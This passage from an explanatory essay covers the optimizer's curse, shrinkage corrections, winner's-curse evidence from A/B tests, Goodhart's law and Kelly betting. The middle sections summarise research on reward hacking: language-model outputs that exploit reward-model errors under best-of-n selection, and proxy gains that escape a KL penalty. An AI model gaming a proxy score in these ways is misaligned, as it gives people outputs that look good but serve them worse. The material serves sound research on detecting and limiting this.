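| A | 10 | 6 | 9/(9 + 36) = 0.20 | 5 + 0.20 × 5 = 6.0 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 9/(9 + 4) = 0.69 | 5 + 0.69 × 3 = 7.1 |

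Plan A has the higher estimate, but plan B has the higher expected value once the calculation includes the prior, so even a risk-neutral chooser would prefer B. If the errors are independent, B has about a 63% chance of being worth more. The rule is still to pick the plan with the highest score, but the score now includes a correction for the prior.

A comment on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels contain random errors of up to 19 coins either way, and the highest is 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label therefore gets five fewer coins than the exactly labelled box holds.

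The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a choice among 30 charities. Their true effects, in lives saved per million dollars, had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. The estimates had a standard error of 50 for half the charities and 200 for the other half. The highest estimate came from the imprecise half 93% of the time, and the chooser picked from the wrong half about 70% of the time.

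The shrinkage formula explains this result. The top estimate among the 15 imprecise charities averages about 388 lives, but its weight is 0.2, so that charity really saves about 78. The top estimate among the precise charities averages 194 lives, with a weight of 0.8, so that charity saves about 155. When titotal applied shrinkage before choosing, the chooser picked from the precise half 90% of the time and from the correct half 75% of the time.

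When nobody knows which estimates are imprecise, an extremely high estimate is itself a warning sign. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which found that the top performer can predictably be the wrong choice if reliability varies enough.

For example, suppose the prior is the one in the table, and half the plans have a standard error of 2 and half have a standard error of 20. The expected true value is about 7.4 for a plan with an estimate of 10, but only 5.3 for a plan with an estimate of 20, because nearly all estimates that high come from the imprecise half.

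### When the prior is wrong

Plan B's advantage depends on the prior. If the true values had a standard deviation above 6.6 instead of 3, plan A would stay ahead, because a high estimate would more often reflect a real difference. Plan A would also stay ahead if the prior mean were above 7.2. Most of A's shrunken estimate comes from the prior, so a higher prior mean raises A's estimate more than B's.

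The two plans may also need different priors. As titotal points out, the weight w depends only on the ratio of the spread of the errors to the spread of the true values. If one type of plan has errors twice as large as another's, but its true values also vary twice as much, its estimates should get the same weight.

Statisticians often estimate the prior from the options themselves, a method called empirical Bayes. The estimates vary more than the true values do, because they include errors. Subtracting the variance of the errors from the variance of the estimates gives an estimate of how much the true values vary.

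Berman and colleagues warn that this is unreliable with few options. In their version for two options, the farmer would square the observed gap of 2 points to get 4, then subtract the two error variances of 25. The result is negative, so the method sets the spread of true returns to zero and gives both crops the same estimate, 9%. With many options, the method can still underestimate one that is far better than the rest.

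Correcting for the curse is also difficult in charity evaluation, because evaluators rarely find out a programme's true effect. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction, partly for such reasons, but it does discount some weak evidence. It multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. Adding a full correction for the curse to that discount would partly count the same problem twice.

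An imperfect prior can still be better than none. Kessler's *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* deliberately gave the shrinkage method the wrong prior in simulations modelled on product experiments at Amazon. The shrunken estimates were still less biased than the raw ones unless the true effects were more than twice as spread out as the prior assumed. But *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary shrinkage could do more harm than leaving the estimates alone when a few true effects were far larger than a normal distribution would allow.

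The hybrid method shrinks extreme estimates less than ordinary shrinkage does. If the standard error and the prior standard deviation are both 1 and the prior mean is zero, ordinary shrinkage halves every estimate, so 2 becomes 1 and 10 becomes 5. The hybrid method reduces 2 to about 1.1 but 10 only to about 9.6. This works well if extreme estimates come from real effects, but if they come from extreme errors, the method leaves most of the error in place.

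Even with the right prior, it matters how the estimates were selected. According to Mudd and colleagues, shrinkage needs no further adjustment if a company tests many different ideas once each and launches the successful ones. Further adjustment is needed if the company tests one idea many times and keeps only the successful tests, because the discarded tests also contained information about that idea.

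### The satisficer's curse

The curse can arise even without comparing options, because a satisficer, who accepts any option that seems good enough, also tends to favour overestimates. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) defines this version as the systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Marks considers it the most general of several related curses, including the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse of auctions, in which the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize.

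Kessler gives a formula for the size of the effect. If an option has true value v and standard error e, and the chooser accepts it only when its estimate exceeds k, the average overestimate among accepted cases is

e × φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), where z = (k − v)/e

Suppose the farmer's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the farmer plants any crop with an estimated return above 10%. A crop that really returns 8% passes about 34% of the time, and when it does, its estimate averages 13.3%, which is 5.3 points too high. A crop that really returns 20% passes almost every time. Because the threshold removes few of its low estimates, those that pass are only 0.3 points too high on average.

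A stricter threshold lets fewer poor options pass but increases the overestimate for those that do. Many companies launch a new feature only if its measured effect is statistically significant, which usually means at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true effect is one standard error, estimates that pass this test average about 2.5 standard errors, or two and a half times the true effect.

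### Evidence from online experiments

Technology companies can study this overestimation closely because they run thousands of randomised experiments, or A/B tests, in which different users see different versions of a product. Researchers who study A/B tests usually call it the winner's curse.

When Kessler applied shrinkage to the features that met a standard launch rule in Amazon's 2023 tests, their estimated total effect fell by nearly 60%. The correction also raised one product group's share of the total by about 40% and cut another's by about half. A company that allocates money by raw estimates could therefore reward the wrong teams. But Kessler did not retest the features, so the 60% figure is itself an estimate that depends on the prior.

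Mudd and colleagues took 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new users and measured how far the original estimates were from the repeat results. The average error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates. Ordinary shrinkage reduced it by about 12%, to 1.121, and the hybrid method reduced it by about 21%, to 1.012. Part of the remaining error comes from chance errors in the repeat tests, which no correction to the original estimates could remove.

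At Meta, shrinkage mainly improved the estimates themselves, and there is little sign in the same data that the raw intervals badly misstated the uncertainty. In an earlier paper with the same title, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) report that the raw 90% intervals had a coverage of 92%, against 91% for both shrinkage methods.

Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* that the upward bias in winning estimates shrinks as each experiment includes more users, but not as a company runs more experiments of the same size. Adding up a thousand winning estimates therefore gives a precise total that is still too high.

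Their solution is to pick the winner using some users and measure its result using others. They split the users in each experiment into groups, pick the winner with one group left out, and measure the winner's result in that group. They repeat this for every group and average the results. The method has a slight downward bias, because each choice uses a little less data than the real decision would.

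Chou and colleagues used this method on 123 past experiments at Netflix to compare rules for deciding what to launch. They estimated that a new rule would have increased the total gain by 33% over the old one, and Netflix adopted it. The 33% doesn't measure the size of the curse.

Choosing with one part of the data and measuring with the other improves the forecast, but choosing with less data makes mistakes more likely. If the farmer chose between the two crops with half the data, the chance of picking the worse one would rise from 39% to 42%. A company can avoid these extra mistakes by choosing with all the data and splitting it only to forecast the winner's performance.

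Berman and colleagues compared such methods in simulations based on the testing platform Optimizely, with 5,700 visitors per experiment and between 2 and 10 versions of a page. They assumed that 82% of versions made no difference. Picking the version with the highest raw average gave the lowest regret for every number of versions. For forecasting the winner's performance, splitting the data worked best with few versions, while shrinkage and a resampling method became more competitive as the number of versions increased.

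Testing more versions with the same total number of visitors makes the winner's curse worse, because there are more chances for a lucky result and each version gets fewer visitors. In the Optimizely setting, about 63% of visitors take the desired action, such as a purchase. If no version made any difference, the winner of two would look about 0.5 percentage points better than it was, and the winner of ten about 3.1 points better.

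The bootstrap, a resampling method, imitates the original choice. The analyst draws many artificial samples from the recorded data, picks the winner in each, and checks how far its average in that sample exceeds its average in the full data. Subtracting the typical excess from the real winner's estimate corrects for the bias. Xu, Thomadsen and Zhang (2025), in *The Winner's Curse in Data-Driven Decision-Making*, found economically significant overestimates in A/B testing, personalised targeting and the choice of which products to stock. Their version of the bootstrap reduced the overestimates in most settings they studied.

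The bias can be harder to detect when a fitted model is used both to choose a plan and to estimate its results. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that proposed ways of making decisions from data. All but two judged their proposals by outcomes a model predicted. The paper shows that large false gains can appear even if the model is accurate, the original data come from a randomised experiment and the analyst splits the sample. Based on this result and a simulation of matching refugees to places to live, it strongly advises against judging a proposal by a model's predictions.

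## When the plan is scored on a stand-in for the real goal

The optimizer's curse arises even when every estimate measures the right thing. Often nobody can measure the right thing, and the chooser ranks plans by a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for the real goal. A farmer might rank crops by this year's profit, for example, while also caring about the condition of the soil. For each plan,

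score = true value + error

The error now includes whatever the score leaves out, so repeating the measurement doesn't remove it. The true quality of the top-scoring plans depends on how common very large errors are and whether some kinds of plan have larger errors than others.

### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

Suppose that true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A plan that scores 6 then has an expected true value of 3. This is the shrinkage formula with a prior mean of 0 and a weight of one half. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the same formula to proxies.

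A plan can score 6 with a true value of 3 and an error of 3, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 6. Under the normal distribution, the first combination is about 8,100 times as likely as the second, because very large deviations are much rarer than moderate ones. The expected true value always rises with the score, so the top-scoring plan is still the best choice.

The tail of a heavy-tailed distribution falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so extreme values are much more common. For example, the probability density of an error x might be proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². These errors also have a standard deviation of 1, but now a true value of zero plus an error of six is about 6.6 times as likely as a true value of three plus an error of three.

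| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

Up to a score of about 3, the heavy-tailed errors do no more harm than normal errors with the same standard deviation, because most of them are smaller. Above that, a higher score implies a lower true value. A plan that scores 20 is almost certainly an ordinary plan with an enormous error.

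Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They consider all plans that score above some threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of these plans falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. Their proof considers four ways in which a plan could pass a very high threshold t:

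- Its true value is very low. This is rare to begin with, and the plan would need an error even larger than t.
- Its true value is ordinary, and the error supplies almost all of the score.
- Its true value and its error are both fairly large. With heavy-tailed errors, this is less likely than a single huge error.
- Its true value is close to t or above it. This is much rarer than an error of that size, because true values have the lighter tail.

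Almost all the plans that pass therefore have ordinary true values. Their scores are also a poor guide to which of them are better, because the tail of the error distribution is flat. In the example, an error of 20 is 81% as likely as an error of 19, so a plan with a true value of 1 has hardly any advantage over a plan with a true value of 0. Under the normal distribution, an error of 20 is only about three billionths as likely as an error of 19.

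The outcome depends on how the two tails compare. If true values had the same heavy-tailed distribution as the errors, a score of 6 would again imply an expected true value of 3, by symmetry, but any particular plan with that score would be more likely to have a true value near 0 or 6 than near 3. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are independent and their tail falls faster than any exponential, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

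Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard in training language models, which is to penalise departures from the model's original behaviour. The departure is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose the original model's scores follow the heavy-tailed distribution above, and the trained model scores over 100 in 1% of cases but otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by more than 1, while the divergence is only about 0.1. If it instead scores over 10,000 in 0.01% of cases, the average still rises by more than 1, but the divergence is only about 0.002. If scores followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, scoring over 100 in 1% of cases would produce a divergence of about 50. Kwa and colleagues show that, with heavy-tailed errors, a model can reach any average score with almost no penalty and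 no gain in true value.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate several mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise, as in the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable because every inexact measure differs from the goal.

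In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to plans outside the range where the usual relation between score and goal holds. *Embedded Agency* uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, and noise in that relation produces regressional Goodhart. But the relation itself was different at the height of Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, who was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk.

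A plan can score well on a stand-in but do badly on the real goal because the model behind the score is too simple. Suppose the true benefit of x units of fertiliser is 10x − x², but the farmer has only tried amounts between 0 and 1. In that range, the straight line 9x is always within 0.25 of the true benefit. At 10 units, the line predicts a benefit of 90, but the true benefit is zero. The best amount is 5 units, with a benefit of 25.

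The relation between the stand-in and the real goal can also change abruptly at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they can handle. A model that relates their readings to wind damage could be accurate in ordinary winds but wrong in storms.

Two further forms depend on what people do with the measure. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the score in a way that does not affect the goal, as when a teacher raises students' marks without teaching them anything. In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the measure for their own ends. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

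In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which optimising the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which version applies. But if errors are independent of the plans' true values, the plans that score above a threshold can't be worse on average than plans picked at random, because a higher true value always makes a plan more likely to pass. They can be worse only if the score conflicts with something it leaves out.

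### Attributes left out of the score

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once, and each has a minimum. A machine maximises a score that depends on only some of the attributes.

If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that counts towards the score. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

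Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the score counts only revenue and engagement, the machine raises each of those to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero. The score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true total falls from 20 to 14.1.

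The damage in this example is limited because the squared constraint makes negative values use up resources too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify when the damage has no limit. Pushing any attribute far enough up or down must lead to a state that is impossible or very bad overall, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. The true value then eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the score includes. This typically happens when each extra unit of an attribute brings less benefit or uses more resources than the last.

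Without such diminishing returns, an incomplete score can be harmless. Suppose a farmer gives up one unit of soil quality for each extra unit of profit, and a unit of profit is always worth two units of soil quality. A farmer who maximises profit alone then gains two units of value for every one lost, however poor the soil becomes. Leaving soil quality out of the score becomes harmful if each further loss matters more as the soil gets poorer.

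One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody has written them down. Another is to keep revising the score to include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the true value as long as the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revisions. If the machine might waste resources, the guarantee no longer holds, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

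### Siren worlds and limited search

In the "siren worlds" thought experiment, someone searches every possible future world and picks the one that looks best on inspection. A siren world looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering. An evil designer could create one, but the argument doesn't depend on a designer. If such a world is possible, a complete search will find it, and it may look better than any world that is actually good.

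A less sinister problem is a "marketing world", which has no hidden evil but is good mainly at impressing the inspector. Extra checks don't solve either problem, because the search then favours worlds that also pass those checks.

The proposed remedy is to search less. Suppose one world in 1,000 is acceptable, one in 10 million is a siren world, and siren worlds always get the highest score. A random sample of 5,000 worlds has a 99.3% chance of including an acceptable world and only a 0.05% chance of including a siren world. In a sample of 50 million, the chance of a siren world rises to 99.3%, and the search would choose it. More generally, picking the best of n ordinary options can multiply the average harm that the score leaves out by at most n. Other ways to limit the search are to pick at random among all the worlds that look acceptable, or to consider only the results of a few realistic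 decisions. Even 25 yes-or-no decisions produce only about 33 million worlds.

Critics objected that accepting a lower score does not by itself improve what the score omits. Suppose that, among the acceptable worlds, the score is unrelated to the qualities it omits. The top-scoring world is then unlikely to be the best one, but in those qualities it is as good on average as a random acceptable world. A less demanding search might therefore return worlds that score lower without being better in other ways.

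The objection is correct, so the case for limited search needs a further premise. It could be that the very highest scores come mostly from rare, deceptive options, as in the numerical example, or that raising the score uses resources needed for things it omits, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Realistic options may also be better because, as the critics pointed out, people helped to shape them, and people already care about many things that the score leaves out.

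### What happens as selection gets stronger

Researchers can measure these effects with language models. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same question, and a second model, called a reward model, scores them. The user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Developers train reward models to predict which answers people prefer, so the score is a proxy for those preferences. A larger n means stronger selection for a high score.

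In Gao and colleagues' early experiments, a large reward model played the part of the human judges, and its scores counted as the true value. Smaller reward models learned from its judgements and then chose the answers. As n increased, the true value first rose and then fell, following the formula

true value = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d² is the KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

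The formula implies that the true value peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In terms of n, the fall is very gradual. If the peak came at n = 100, the whole gain would not disappear until about n = 5 million. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. In models trained by reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early.

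The decline can start much sooner when the training data are poor. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, a rate similar to the disagreement between human judges. Performance fell once n exceeded 16.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive four possible patterns for the average true value as n increases: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The average changes direction at most once if true value itself changes direction at most once as the score increases. They state that this holds for any relation between score and true value, but a complicated relation can produce several turns.

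In one experiment, the score was misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where a higher score meant a lower true value. This matters because the highest-scoring of 50 answers comes from that top 5% about 92% of the time. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, picking at random but favouring higher-scoring answers achieved roughly 10% more true value than always taking the top-scoring one.

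Khalaf and colleagues also trained reward models on preference data with 25% wrong labels and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the true value rose and then fell, stopping at the right n or using the softer rule kept it near its peak. In some runs the score was misleading from the start, and it was best not to select at all. Finding the right setting requires knowing the true value of some answers.

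### Why the true value falls

Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed errors can't explain a fall in true value if they are independent of it. Independent heavy-tailed errors could, so Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. The scores looked approximately normal on answers written by a language model. The evidence from random text was less clear, but still consistent with light tails. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments depended on the true value.

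They give an example in which such dependence does damage without heavy tails. True values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Plans with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have no error. The errors average zero at every true value, but almost all the highest scores still go to mediocre plans, because only their scores contain errors. However high the threshold, the expected true value of the plans that pass it does not grow without limit. (Kwa and colleagues say that it approaches 0, but the correct limit is 1, since plans near the top of the mediocre range need slightly smaller errors.)

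Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) found a similar pattern in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, with 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

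Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. The highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln n). If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers are more spread out, correct answers tend to win when n is small and wrong answers when n is large. The two are level at about

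n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)]

For one reward model, on school mathematics problems, the average scores of correct and wrong answers were 1.2 points apart, with standard deviations of about 0.70 and 1.18, which gives an n* of about 22. For another reward model on harder problems, n* exceeds 10³⁰, so the decline would never occur in practice. These figures use averages over many problems, and n* varies between problems.

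Correct answers had the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread in about 71% of cases, so the theory predicts that accuracy will eventually fall in most of them. The fall may begin only at a very large n, however. With the smallest reward model tested, overall accuracy rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192, the largest n, and was still rising. In the subset of cases with over-optimisation, accuracy peaked at 16.3% and then fell to 3.7%, but these figures exaggerate the typical effect because the subset contains only cases where selection went wrong.

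The evidence therefore links heavy tails to failure less closely than the theory might suggest. Current reward models can fail without heavy-tailed errors, because their scores often vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones. Yano and colleagues show that best-of-n can keep improving even with heavy-tailed scores if correct answers dominate the upper tail.

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the damage. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts how aggressively to select based on the upper tail of the scores. Averaging or otherwise combining several reward models helps, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes it does not eliminate the problem.

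Yano and colleagues estimate n* from the scores alone and stop sampling when they reach it. They treat the higher-scoring group of answers as probably correct, which was usually true in their data. With the smallest reward model and a limit of 8,192 answers, early stopping saved about 28% of the samples and left overall accuracy at 37.3%. In the cases with over-optimisation, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%, but the same reward model achieved 15.8% with 32 answers.

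## How risk aversion changes the choice

A chooser who worries about fragile plans can give up some average return in exchange for a narrower spread of outcomes. This helps even when the chooser knows every probability exactly and the score leaves nothing out, because maximising an average can still lead to almost certain ruin.

### Staking everything on a good bet

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a gambler can bet on heads at even money, so a win pays as much as the stake. Each unit staked gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so a gambler who maximises expected wealth stakes everything in every round. After ten rounds, the average result is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times the starting money. But the gambler has money left only if all ten bets win, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. That outcome leaves the gambler with 1,024 times the starting money and accounts for the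 whole average.

The Bell Labs researcher John Kelly pointed out this problem in a paper on communication theory. As Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, observed, a gambler who keeps staking everything goes broke with probability one. Kelly considered a gambler who instead stakes a fixed fraction f of current wealth in each round. After W wins and L losses,

wealth = starting wealth × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

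In a long game, the share of wins approaches the true probability p, so the logarithm of wealth grows by about

G(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

per round. The slope of this function is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = 2p − 1. For the 60% coin, the best stake is 20% of current wealth, and wealth then typically grows by about 2% per round. This is the Kelly rule.

| Stake in each round | Average wealth after ten rounds | Median wealth after ten rounds | Chance of ending with less than the start |
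|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 99.4% |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | 62% |
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 37% |
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 37% |

Larger stakes always raise the average, but above 20% they lower the long-run growth rate. At about 39%, close to twice the Kelly stake, growth falls to zero. Beyond that point the gambler is almost sure to lose nearly everything in the long run, even though the odds are in their favour on every bet.

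### Concave utility

The Kelly rule is equivalent to maximising expected utility when utility is the logarithm of wealth. This function is concave, so each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. Going from 100 to 200 adds only as much utility as going from 50 to 100. Losing a given amount therefore reduces utility by more than winning the same amount raises it, so someone with concave utility prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average.

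The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the chooser values equally. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility and $100 of savings has a free ticket that pays $100 or nothing on a fair coin toss. They value this position the same as having √(100 × 200), or about $141, for certain, so the ticket's certainty equivalent is about $41. With savings of $1,000, it is nearly $49, because the same prize is a smaller part of their wealth.

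A risk-averse chooser of this kind still uses a maximisation criterion, but maximises the expected utility of money instead of expected money. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the new objective rules out any stake that could lose everything.

Kelly justified the rule by how wealth grows over repeated bets, not by the value that people attach to money. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by some factor, so the logarithms of these factors add, and the law of large numbers applies to their sum. With probability one, a gambler who follows the rule eventually gets ahead of anyone staking a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead.

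This argument depends on reinvesting the winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and won't let him reinvest what he wins. That gambler should bet the whole dollar every week on the event with the highest expected return. The argument also assumes that play never ends. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of rounds, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune. Someone who values the thousandth million as much as the first has no reason to stake less than everything.

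Few people value money that way, but many still bet too much. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave $25 each to 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals. Participants had half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that came up heads 60% of the time, as the instructions stated. They could keep their final balance, up to $250.

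In this experiment, 28% of the players went bust, and 18 of the 61 staked their whole balance on a single flip at some point. Only 21% reached the limit or came close to it. In simulations, 95% of players who steadily staked between 10% and 20% of their balance reached it. The $25 at stake is a small part of most people's wealth, so some boldness was reasonable, but that can't explain why two thirds of the players bet on tails at least once.

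With no limit on winnings, 300 flips at the Kelly stake would have turned $25 into about $3.2 million on average, but the median result would have been $10,504. Even a risk-averse rule like Kelly's can leave a very large gap between the average and the typical result.

### When the true odds are worse than the estimate

The Kelly stake is calculated from an estimate of the odds. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) lists sensitivity to errors in such estimates and large short-term risk as the two main criticisms of the rule. The table shows the growth rate per round for two stakes when the gambler believes the chance of winning is 60%.

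| True chance of winning | Growth with a 10% stake | Growth with a 20% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5% | −2.0% |
| 55% | +0.5% | 0.0% |
| 60% | +1.5% | +2.0% |
| 65% | +2.5% | +4.0% |

If the true chance of winning is 55%, a gambler who stakes 20% each round typically has slightly less money after 300 rounds than at the start. With a 10% stake, the gambler typically ends with 4.5 times the starting money. If the estimate of 60% is right, the 10% stake still gives about three quarters of the best growth rate.

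A gambler who stakes a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount is using a fractional Kelly rule. For bets with a small advantage, staking c times the Kelly amount achieves about c(2 − c) of the maximum growth. Half the Kelly stake therefore gives about 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the maximum, and twice the Kelly stake gives about zero. Staking 50% too much gives about the same growth as staking 50% too little, but with three times the swings. Staking too much is also more dangerous because a stake can easily exceed twice the Kelly amount, where growth is negative, whereas the smallest possible stake is zero, which gives zero growth.

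The mathematician Edward Thorp, who used the Kelly rule in blackjack and then in the stock market, recommends staking less than it prescribes. In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006), a gambler who bets the full Kelly stake has a one in two chance of losing half the starting money at some point. With half that stake, the chance is one in eight. The chance of doubling the money before halving it rises from two thirds to eight ninths.

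Thorp also argues that forecasts of unusually good investment returns are more likely to be too high than too low. Someone who searches past data for a profitable system may find one that worked by luck, which is another example of the optimizer's curse. A system that does work attracts other investors, which shrinks its advantage.

Uncertainty about the chance of winning would not by itself justify a smaller stake under the Kelly rule. Suppose the gambler thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 55% or 65%. The average growth rate for any fixed stake is then the same as at 60%, because G(f) is linear in p, so the best fixed stake is still 20%. A smaller stake makes sense if the gambler expects the estimate to be too high, or is more risk-averse than a logarithmic utility implies.

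In the first case, the smaller stake has the same effect as shrinking the estimate. Moving the estimated 60% halfway towards an even 50% gives 55%, for which the full Kelly stake is 10%. *Optimal Betting* (2025) reports a more general equivalence between fractional stakes and full stakes based on shrunken estimates. The two adjustments differ when a gambler faces many bets, because shrinkage reduces the stakes most where the estimates are least precise, whereas halving reduces every stake by the same proportion.

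### The mean-variance rule

Investors more often use a rule that the economist Harry Markowitz proposed in *Portfolio Selection* (1952), four years before Kelly's paper. Markowitz began by rejecting the rule of maximising expected return, because it never favours a mixture of investments over the best single one. He added in a footnote that an investor who could also bet against securities would put an infinite amount into the one with the highest expected return.

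The replacement treats expected return as desirable and variance, the average squared deviation from the expected return, as undesirable. One common way to combine them is

score = expected return − (g/2) × variance

where g measures the investor's risk aversion. With g = 0, this is the original rule.

For the farmer with two crops, the estimated returns are 10% and 8%, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the farmer treats the standard error as the risk and puts a share x of the budget into the first crop, then

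expected return = 0.08 + 0.02x

variance = 0.05² × [x² + (1 − x)²]

Moving more of the budget to the first crop adds 0.02 to the expected return per unit of x, and it adds 0.0025g(2x − 1) to the penalty. These are equal when

x = 0.5 + 4/g

If g is 8 or less, x is at least 1 and the farmer still plants only the first crop.

| Risk aversion g | Share in the first crop | Expected return | Standard deviation |
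|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 90% | 9.8% | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 70% | 9.4% | 3.8 points |
| 40 | 60% | 9.2% | 3.6 points |

For small risks, logarithmic utility corresponds to a g of about 1, and staking half the Kelly amount corresponds to a g of about 2. Someone with either of these moderate levels of risk aversion would refuse to stake everything on the 60% coin but would still put the whole farm budget into one crop. The coin can lose the entire stake, while a crop's return is unlikely to be more than 10 points below its estimate.

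The benefit of splitting also depends on how correlated the crops' errors are. If the correlation is r, the first crop's share becomes 0.5 + 4/(g(1 − r)). With a correlation of 0.5, a farmer with a g of 10 goes back to planting only the first crop, because splitting the budget now removes less of the risk. Markowitz similarly argued that diversifying cannot remove all the variance from a portfolio of securities, because their returns are too closely related.

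Treating the standard error as risk has a basis in the mathematics of variance. Bäuerle and MacKay (2026), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning*, split the variance of an investor's wealth into two parts:

total variance = average variance of outcomes when the mean is known + variance due to not knowing the mean

The farmer's standard error belongs to the second part. A fuller calculation would add the yearly variation from the weather. If this variation is independent between the crops and has a standard deviation of 10 points for each, the total variance is five times as large and the first crop's share falls to 0.5 + 0.8/g. At g = 10, the share is 58% instead of 90%.

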